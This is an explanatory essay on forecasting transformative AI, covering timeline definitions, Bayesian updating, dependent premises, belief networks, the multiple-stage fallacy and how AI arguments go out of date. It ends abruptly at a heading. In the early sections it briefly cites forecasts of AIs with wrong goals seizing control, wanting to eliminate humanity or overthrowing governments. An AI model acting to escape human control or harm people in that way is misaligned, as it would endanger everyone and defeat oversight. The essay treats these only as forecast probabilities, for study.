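# Keeping track of the arguments about transformative AI

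## What people forecast about transformative AI and how a forecast is revised

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. The term describes an effect, whatever kind of machine produces it. Two related terms describe abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the mental work people do, and superintelligence is AI that does nearly all of it far better than any person.

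Writers define "transformative AI" differently. In the 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky used the term for AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for AI that could take over the world if its goals clashed with human ones, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

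AI researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters now make predictions about transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which a standing panel of experts compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave the highest probability, 35%, to AI being a technology of the century, like electricity. They also gave 24% to an impact on the scale of agriculture and 11% to one on the scale of the rise of humans, which adds up to about a one in three chance of a change at least as big as farming by 2040.

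### When, how fast and how dangerous

Arguments about transformative AI tend to mix up the separate questions of when it arrives, how fast the world changes after that, and how likely a catastrophe is. Even people who discuss AI for a living do this. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) is the transcript of a November 2026 discussion in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI will likely kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected the outcome from death to loss of control, saying that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to AIs with the wrong goals in a couple of years.

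In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives separate forecasts for AI's arrival, speed and danger. Alexander estimates a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Alexander sees an even chance that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow in less than four years, and an even chance that AI will take less than ten years to spread enough to actually do half of knowledge-work jobs. On these numbers, superhuman AI would probably arrive before AI does half of those jobs. Alexander also sees a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity, which would rise to 50% if companies did only the safety work that normal commercial incentives reward.

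Forecasters can expect transformative AI soon without expecting a high risk of catastrophe. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the 2026 median for the first general AI system was November 2030, and the median gap between a weaker form of AGI and superintelligence was 28 months. Forecasters there put only a 1% chance on human extinction within five years of AGI. That figure should be treated with some caution, because it covers only a narrow kind of catastrophe and no forecaster would survive to be rewarded for predicting it correctly. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, expects both an early date and a high risk. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his estimate of a 1 in 3 chance that, with no slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He separately estimates a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast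 as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Much of the debate about the speed of AI progress concerns an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does so faster. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that this is the right frame for discussing safety, but someone can share that doubt and still expect an intelligence explosion.

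### Two forecasts of two different events

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, asked about AGI half a year earlier, said 2050. These forecasts are more than twenty years apart, but some of the gap may exist because they were made at different times and about different kinds of AI.

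Some of the difference comes from the definitions. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. The institute's AGI requires less skill. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. But it must also be on sale, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. The experts were also forecasting when more than half of their own panel would agree that such a system exists. If a laboratory built a system with the required skill in 2027 but kept it in-house, the institute's question could stay open for years.

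The two forecasts also rest on different conditions. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but only on the assumption that it comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, or 60% overall, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. The forecasters surely disagree, but the gap between 2027 and 2050 doesn't measure how much.

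A single team can also have several dates. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may be timing, from the existence of an AI with particular capabilities to the physical death of every human.

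Two people's forecasts are easier to compare when both answer the same question. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Those dates are thirteen years apart, but they refer to different events. Patel's summary also gives both men's probabilities for the same event, an intelligence explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. They still disagree, but by less than the dates suggest, and both agreed that the difference was not huge.

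### Why a timeline is a distribution

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and is best given as credences spread over years. In 2021, Karnofsky gave credences of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100. Ord's Forethought essay gives a median of 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

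These distributions are skewed because AI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive arbitrarily late. The curve rises quickly to a peak and then trails off for decades, so any single year is a poor summary. In a distribution that Kokotajlo held before the November update, the most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ended after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands the graph and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when AI will arrive, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord thinks this conclusion understates how informative the forecast is, but is still better than "4 years", which nearly everyone would take to mean three to five.

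*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took the year as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Some disagreements about timelines disappear when people compare their full probability distributions. One person says AI could transform the world in a few years, and another says ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord points out that both statements can be true of the same distribution, and that both are true of Ord's own.

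### Premises, cruxes and updates

A credence usually rests on an argument, which relies on statements called premises to reach its conclusion. Kokotajlo's argument in the debate with Erdil has at least three premises. The first is that AI will soon do all of AI research, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. The second is that progress will then probably speed up a great deal. The third is that this faster progress will remove today's limitations, such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn something.

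A crux is a claim that, if settled, would change a person's view of a larger question. Many premises are not cruxes because no one in the conversation doubts them. One crux Erdil named is whether better AIs, working with a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, could keep improving AI research through many orders of magnitude, perhaps packing ten years of progress into six months. Erdil puts the probability of this at about 10–20% over the next three years. If Erdil became convinced of it, most of Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo would disappear.

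An update is a change in credence after new evidence or further thought. For evidence there is an exact rule, and it is simplest in odds. A credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, one part for the claim and four against. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

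This rule follows from Bayes' theorem, in which the probability of a claim given some evidence equals the probability of the evidence given the claim, times the prior probability of the claim, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing this equation by the same equation for the claim's opposite cancels the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose someone has a credence of 20% in the claim that AI will fully automate AI research before 2029. A laboratory then reports that its model has finished a month-long research project unaided. If such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 2 gives odds of 1 to 2, so the credence rises from 20% to 33%. The same result can be checked without the formula by imagining 100 possible worlds. The claim is true in 20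 of them, and the report appears in 12 of those. It is false in the other 80, and the report appears in 24 of those. The claim is therefore true in 12 of the 36 worlds with a report, which is a third.

A ratio of 2 therefore raises a credence of 20% to about 33%, not 40%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Kokotajlo's credence is above 50%, so it is more than two such pieces of evidence away from Erdil's 20%. Starting from 80%, a ratio of 2 raises the credence only to about 89%.

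Under the rule, the strength of evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so people are wrong to measure it by how much the evidence surprised them, as they often do. If the report had been a tenth as likely in both cases, at 6% and 3%, the ratio would still be 2. Lifland and colleagues noted that the speed-up in AI progress they now believe is under way had a probability below 4% even under their most aggressive model. That counts against the model only to the extent that a rival account made the speed-up more probable.

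Choosing the likelihood ratio is harder than doing the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a crucial difference in how much Eli Lifland and Erdil think benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, reveal about progress toward human-level AI. Two people who differ in this way could correctly predict the same test scores and still revise their forecasts by different amounts. Starting from 20%, a reader who gives a jump in scores a ratio of 2 goes to 33%, and one who gives it 1.1 goes to about 22%.

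### Why experience corrects these forecasts slowly

A weather forecaster can check a 30% chance of rain by counting how many of the days given that forecast were wet. Forecasts of transformative AI can't be checked this way, because it arrives at most once and there are no similar cases to average over. If someone gave it a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, neither outcome would refute the forecast. The outcome would also be known too late to be of much use.

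It may not be clear exactly when AGI arrives. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can confidently say that they are below or above the cloud, but not which step took them into it. Developers' predictions can also be vague. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the phrase more precisely before anyone could judge whether the prediction was true.

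Deferring to experts doesn't solve the problem, because experts disagree and it is not obvious who counts as one. Karnofsky observed in 2021 that no field of experts was devoted to forecasting transformative AI. Such forecasting draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability theory, and Karnofsky thought that building AI systems was a different skill from forecasting them. Ord takes the lasting disagreement as a reason for everyone to hold a broader probability distribution, because holding a narrow one means being nearly certain that well-informed people who disagree are wrong.

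Shorter-range predictions do get tested. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had predicted too little. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off, while AI company leaders predicted slightly too much. These results should count against anyone whose late date for transformative AI assumed slow progress up to now, but much less against someone who expected the progress and thinks the hard part is still to come.

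Other signs are harder to interpret. Lee and Thompson (2026) point out in *The five most important debates in AI right now* that outsiders cannot see the best models because the leading companies keep them for internal use. The evaluation group METR gained access to one company and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising.

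This report was the biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast. Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but asked what people had expected such a report to contain, given what the companies were already saying about their own pace. The report was strong evidence for readers who had discounted the companies' statements, but it had a likelihood ratio near 1 for those who had already believed them.

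Keeping a forecast current therefore takes more than the formula. The arguments interact. A belief about automated research bears on arrival, speed and danger, and a careless reader can count the same report several times. The arguments also change quickly, so a survey from May may describe views its respondents no longer hold in November. They are also hard to summarize, since a headline like "AGI by 2050" leaves out the price limit, the panel vote and the 20% chance of no AGI this century.

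## Why interacting arguments cannot be weighed one at a time

Most of the important claims about AI depend on each other, meaning that learning about one should change the credence in others. For example, if Kokotajlo turned out to be right that AI will soon do all of AI research, it would also become more likely that progress will speed up and that today's limitations will disappear. Someone who judges each argument separately and then combines the results could therefore have a sensible credence in every premise and still be far off about how likely transformative AI is by some date.

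### Required and sufficient premises

Suppose a conclusion is true exactly when three premises are all true, and someone gives each premise a credence of 70%. If the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If the premises are either all true or all false, the chance is 70%.

If an argument depends on three premises and each has a credence of 70%, the probability that all three are true can be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how the premises are related. Out of 100 equally likely possible worlds, each premise is false in 30. If the premises are always true or false together, they are false in the same 30 worlds, and all three are true in the other 70. If they are independent, the worlds where they are false overlap only partly, and all three are true in about 34. If no two premises are ever false in the same world, 90 worlds are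 ruled out and 10 remain.

The correct rule uses conditional probabilities, which are the chances of one claim on the assumption that others are true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If A has a 70% chance of being true, A being true raises the chance of B to 85%, and both being true raises the chance of C to 95%, then the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 57%.

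A premise is sufficient if it establishes the conclusion by itself. Suppose any one of three routes would lead to a catastrophe, and each has a 30% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 34%, so the chance of catastrophe is 66%. If either all three happen or none does, the chance of catastrophe is only 30%. Treating claims as independent when they tend to be true together therefore leads to different errors depending on how the argument is laid out. It makes a conclusion seem too unlikely if all the claims are required, and too likely if any one of them is sufficient.

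People notice the mistake with required premises more often than the mistake with alternative routes, which the pseudonymous writer TFD describes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. Anyone who slightly overestimates the probability of each route and lists enough routes can make almost any event look likely. TFD adds that people rarely do this sum explicitly, and instead just call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

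### Counting the same evidence twice

Dependence between pieces of evidence causes a similar problem. Suppose someone starts at even odds and meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 4 to 1, a credence of 80%. The person then hears the same evidence from another source, mistakes it for new evidence and multiplies by 4 again. The odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, although the person has learned nothing new. A third hearing would raise the credence to 98%.

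The likelihood ratio for a second piece of evidence must take the first as already known. If the second merely repeats the first, the ratio is 1, because people will repeat a report whether or not its claim is true. Many cases fall between pure repetition and independent evidence. A careful reanalysis of the same data might deserve a ratio of 1.5, which would raise the odds from 4:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%.

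It is easy to count the same evidence more than once when following news about AI. Suppose someone reads METR's report on Anthropic, then the revised forecast by Lifland and colleagues, then a column by a writer whom the revised forecast impressed. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the revision, so the reader mostly has one report and two reactions to it, rather than three separate reasons to expect faster progress. The reactions count for something, since Lifland and colleagues know the subject well and might have found the report unconvincing, but they should count for less than two more reports would. Similarly, a survey of fifty experts who have all read the same few documents provides much less evidence than a survey of fifty who reached their views separately.

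### How quickly the task grows

Suppose a person's view of AI rests on 20 yes-or-no claims. Checking every pair for dependence would take 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 checks, which is tedious but possible. It still wouldn't be enough, because claims can be independent in every pair and yet depend on one another as a group. For example, after two fair coins are tossed, three claims might be that the first landed heads, that the second landed heads, and that the two match. Learning how one coin landed leaves the probability of a match at 50%, but learning how both landed determines whether they match.

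A full account of interacting claims needs a probability for every combination of true and false. Twenty claims have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so the last one follows from the rest, which leaves 1,048,575 to choose. Someone who settled one a minute for eight hours every day would need about six years. Twenty claims is a small number for this subject, and Mowshowitz's list of cruxes is far longer.

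A belief network, also known as a Bayesian network, makes the task manageable by leaving out most of the connections. It is a diagram in which arrows point to each claim from the claims it directly depends on. Each claim has a table of its probabilities, one for every combination of those claims being true or false. If no claim has more than two arrows pointing to it, each table needs at most four numbers, so a network of 20 claims needs at most 80 instead of about a million. Multiplying the right entries from the tables gives the probability of any combination of the claims being true or false.

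In a small example, three required premises all depend on a fourth claim, that AI will greatly speed up AI research, and on nothing else. The fourth claim has a 50% chance of being true. Each premise has a 90% chance if the fourth claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, so each has a credence of 70%, as before. The chance that all three premises are true is 0.9³, or 73%, if research speeds up, and 0.5³, or 12.5%, if it doesn't. Those two cases are equally likely, so the overall chance is their average, 43%, compared with 34% for independent premises. The calculation takes seven numbers, and someone without a diagram could do it by supposing first that the shared claim is true and then that it is false.

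The weak point is deciding which arrows to leave out, because each omission is a judgement about the world. In this example, the network would give the wrong answer if the premises also shared another cause, such as a shortage of chips. Probability models of AI risk require many such judgements.

### What computers can work out

Once someone has drawn a belief network and filled in its tables, a computer still has to calculate the probability of one claim given what is known about others, which is called inference. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains the main results plainly. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every possible network, one whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem, would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many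 logic puzzles. Nobody has found fast methods for those problems, and most researchers believe that none exist.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, by Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, uses a construction of this kind. Each unknown in the puzzle becomes a node whose values are all equally likely. Each condition becomes a node that is true exactly when the unknowns satisfy it, and a chain of further nodes leads to a final node that is true only if every condition holds. The final node therefore has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The paper's small example has four unknowns with three possible values each. Three of the 81 combinations satisfy all the conditions, so the probability is 1 in 27. A method that could always quickly tell whether such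 a probability was above zero could quickly solve every puzzle of this type.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate inference is NP-hard. According to the textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, this is true even if the estimate only has to be within less than 0.5 of the correct probability. Answering "50%" to every question is never off by more than 0.5, so no fast method can guarantee a smaller error on every network unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

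These results describe the worst cases and how the work grows with the number of claims. A forecast from 20 claims can still be computed, since an ordinary laptop can add up their million or so combinations in a moment. The hard part is finding a sound probability for each combination. With 100 claims there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and whether exact inference is possible depends on the structure of the network.

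The relevant feature of the structure is its treewidth, which is roughly how many claims a method must consider together at any one step. A chain in which each claim depends only on the one before has a treewidth of 1. If each of 20 claims has a direct link to every other, the treewidth is 19. The standard method's running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the number of claims, so a chain of a thousand claims is easy. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved that if a standard conjecture about hard puzzles is true, no method that accepts every network can stay fast as the treewidth grows.

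Approximation can also help. Huggins describes a fast randomized method, published by Dagum and Luby in 1997, that works as long as no claim's probability varies too much with the claims it depends on. A change from 20% to 60% is fine, but a change from almost impossible to almost certain is the kind that makes it possible to encode a logic puzzle in a network. Very unlikely outcomes cause a different problem for methods that simulate random worlds and count how often an outcome occurs, as Dagum and Chavez (1993) noted in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*. An outcome with a 0.4% chance should occur about 40 times in 10,000 simulated worlds. A one-in-a-million outcome will probably not occur at all, so the count would give no idea how rare it is.

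Some cognitive scientists have suggested that human brains get around the problem by approximating. In the letter *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij replied that approximation can't be the whole explanation, because the approximate versions are just as hard in general. When quick methods do work well, it is because the problems have some simplifying structure. So it seems that a person who forms an overall impression of the AI debate must either be relying on a much simpler picture of how the claims connect or be getting some of the answers wrong.

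### How many connected claims people can hold in mind

Experiments suggest that people can reason about only a few interacting variables at once. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another, as when extra computing power helps AI progress only if there is enough data. In a three-way interaction, that dependence itself depends on a third variable. The researchers chose this task because it is hard to break into smaller parts, so people have to consider all the variables together. People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. They did no better than chance on a five-way interaction, and the researchers concluded that the limit is about four variables.

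This roughly matches research on working memory, which holds information while a person is using it. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan puts its central limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Researchers dispute how to count the items, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains, and a single item can be a "chunk" containing a lot of detail. An expert may hold a whole familiar argument about computing power as one chunk. This leaves room for other arguments but hides which premises the argument shares with them.

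People also seem to forget how items are linked before they forget the items themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and then tested them on a randomly chosen word. They made more errors with longer lists because they forgot where each word went, not which words were on the list. Their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list, and rarely words that hadn't been on it.

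Remembering word lists for a few seconds is very different from following a debate for years, and people who follow the debate can write things down. But if something similar happens with arguments, a reader would remember a dozen claims about AI but forget which ones support which others, and that information accounts for the difference between 34% and 70%.

### Silver's six stages and the multiple-stage fallacy

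A popular way to make a large question manageable is to split it into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver used this method to estimate Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance at about 75%.

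The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a tiny number. He saw three errors in it. People use each stage's ordinary probability instead of its probability given that all the earlier stages succeeded. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so adding stages can make the final probability as low as they like. The market's 75% in March meant something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of surviving the convention. Many people would have thought those figures overconfident in a forecast.

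The error Yudkowsky describes about conditional probabilities is hard to avoid even for someone who knows about it. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a person's picture of the race less than watching it happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, points out that Silver's 2% may not have been unreasonable in August. The mistake was to suppose that the next stage would still be a coin toss after Trump had already beaten the odds four times.

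Yudkowsky recommended never using the method, and gave as his worst example the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics was to work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought they were all very unlikely. He had also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had been high enough. He admitted one fault, which was that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

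Kaufman's broader defence was that splitting a question into steps often works. Businesses estimate what share of website visitors will click, register and pay, and they do much better this way than by guessing the final number. In the comments on Kaufman's Facebook post about the dispute, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters routinely multiplied steps. Both are fair points against banning the method entirely. But a business can measure each conditional rate from thousands of visitors, and nobody can do that for the stages on the way to transformative AI.

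The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so the dispute is about whether people can supply the right numbers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how hard this is, using Kaufman's estimates for cryonics. They gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen successfully. If that surprising outcome did happen, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful. That should raise the chance that someone would then develop the technology for revival, and the chances of most of the other steps.

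Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses the claim that people also make the opposite mistake, failing to multiply when they should and so overestimating the chance of getting through a chain of independent events. Van Gelder thinks Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why. In everyday life, getting through one stage is usually a sign that the next will go well, so people may be applying a sensible habit in cases where it doesn't work.

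### Ten factors for 2043

The best-known use of this method on AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a June 2023 forecast that Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance of AI that does almost every valuable job for no more than a human would cost, a stricter standard than having effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. They split that outcome into ten conditions.

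| Condition | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find good enough algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI picks up skills more quickly than people do | 40% | 24% |
| An hour of human-level work costs under $25 to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry makes good robots cheaply and in bulk | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and electricity output grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't push the date past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
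| Delays that AI itself causes don't | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic doesn't | 90% | 0.42% |
| An economic depression doesn't | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded the standard objection that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number, but answered that their probabilities were properly conditional. For example, they assumed that a world close to the target would be building chip factories and power stations much faster than the world of 2023. They also argued that their conditions were general enough to cover every realistic path, and invited readers to try their own numbers, expecting few to get above 10%.

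But the opposite prediction can also be split into steps. For there to be no such AI by 2043, each of the twenty years from 2023 to 2042 has to pass without it. Someone who gave each year a 90% chance of doing so, given that the earlier ones had, would get 0.9²⁰, or 12%. That leaves an 88% chance that the AI arrives. To agree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, that person would have to give each year an average of about 99.98%, a figure most people would hesitate to write down. Both methods are logically valid, but with reasonable-looking numbers the first gives a 0.4% chance of arrival and the second gives 88%. Using both is a useful check, since the chance of arrival from one and the chance of no arrival from the other should add up to 100%.

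Paul Christiano made a more specific objection in the comments on the forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. He thought the case was "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to go right separately. He compared it to five random quantities, each equally likely to land above or below its average. The chance that all five land above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum does is 1 in 2, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. In the same way, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and very capable AI could make up for mediocre robots.

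Sanders replied that the framework dealt with this by using conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that conditional probabilities don't help, and on his example he was right. Even if the first four quantities are known to be above average, the fifth still has a one in two chance of being above average, so multiplying the five probabilities still gives 1 in 32. The error is treating five things that help as if all five were required. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism after finding that the forecast's estimate of running costs allowed for AI far more efficient than the brain, but this left him unsure what the separate figures for algorithms and learning were for.

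They had a similar exchange about war. Christiano objected that a war over Taiwan would make the AI harder to build by 2043 without making it impossible. Sanders explained that the 70% was the chance that no war would delay it beyond 2043, and that most wars would not delay it that long. With that definition, the multiplication is valid. Christiano then pointed out that the 70% no longer described a separate event and was just a discount for having thought about war, and that a fair list would also include considerations that bring the date forward.

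Near the end, Sanders suggested that their biggest disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself. If self-improvement was fast, he said, his conditional probabilities would look "too low and too independent" to Christiano. Christiano agreed. Self-improvement would then act like the shared claim in the four-claim example above, because it affects algorithms, costs and robots at once. The table has no separate row for it, so each of the ten rows has to include its effect separately.

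Three and a half years later, some of these factors are out of date, most clearly the one for learning. Sanders had expected practice in the real world to be a bottleneck, and pointed to self-driving cars, which were learning more slowly than teenagers. For work at a computer, the bottleneck has been much less severe. Companies train models by having many copies practise in parallel on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The models now do research-level mathematics and software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 40% looks far too low for that kind of work, though it may still be reasonable for physical skills, which the definition also includes.

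The 16% for running costs now looks too low as well. It relied on comparisons with the brain, which the forecast put at roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, according to Christiano's reading. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word or part of a word needs about two operations per parameter. At 100 words a second, that is 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, five million times less than the lower figure for the brain. Models can't yet do every job, so this doesn't settle the question, but it shows that a lot of skilled work needs far less computing than that. The 60% for algorithms also looks low, although the event it refers to was never clearly defined. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt gave perhaps a 90% chance that 2023 algorithms would be enough for AGI on impossibly powerful chips, so whether the algorithms exist depends on how much computing power is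 assumed.

Events have done less to settle the remaining factors. Robots still limit how much physical work AI can do. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI since 2023, but if the risk of war was spread evenly over the period, that only raises the estimated chance that war won't derail it from 70% to about 75%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the last seven factors in their forecast for a world in which the AI arrived late and was expensive to run, so a reader who raises the first three to 100% has reason to raise the other seven too. Cheaper AI needs fewer new chips, and AI that is good at engineering should help design better robots. Sanders made a similar point about wars and other disruptions, which are much less likely to delay the AI past 2043 if it could otherwise arrive years earlier. With the first three factors at 100%, the product would be 10% if the other seven stayed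 the same and 48% if each rose to 90%.

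## How arguments about AI go out of date

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast for 2043 looked dated after about three years, and many arguments about AI last only a few months. An argument can fail because a fact it relied on stops being true, which is easy to notice. It can also fail because a trend changes slope, because someone finds another way to a result it seemed to rule out, or because people start using its main term for something else. These failures are easier to miss, since every sentence of the argument may still be true in the sense its author meant.

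### Four ways an argument expires

The clearest example of a changed fact comes from mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls asking Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, two years earlier why language models knew so much about so many fields but never connected ideas to make discoveries. At the time, the lack of discoveries was a good reason to doubt that AI would do research soon. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Todd notes that in a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a result of this kind. People who expected a long timeline because AI had made no discoveries now need a different reason.

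A trend can change some time before anyone is sure that it has. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its estimate of the doubling time for that length from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Over two years, a doubling time of 5.5 months multiplies the length by about 21, and one of 4 months multiplies it by 64. Part of the revision came from a new version of METR's test rather than from better models. In early 2025 it was also unclear to Todd whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and his forecasts were too low.

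An argument in Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* went out of date because of a new route to AI that learns the way people do. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments that taught models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel thought this effort would be pointless if human-like learners were close, and was "moderately bearish in the short term". Models still don't learn like people. But by November 2026 Patel had concluded that they don't need to before they automate AI research, because computers can check so much of that research. Patel also concluded that AIs doing the research could then invent the better learner.

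Changes of meaning can be the hardest to spot. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027", but Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction comes with no definition of AGI to score it against. Benaich otherwise grades his predictions strictly. His rule is to test a prediction against all its conditions, not just the easiest, and he judged two of the previous year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong.

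The term "recursive self-improvement", which refers to the loop that would drive an intelligence explosion, is also used more loosely now. In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said that new models had been instrumental in their own development. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports that this started a debate about whether the loop had begun. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what should count as recursive self-improvement. An argument that the full loop leads quickly to superintelligence doesn't automatically apply to a model that helps its developers.

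### Wiblin's explanation of 2025

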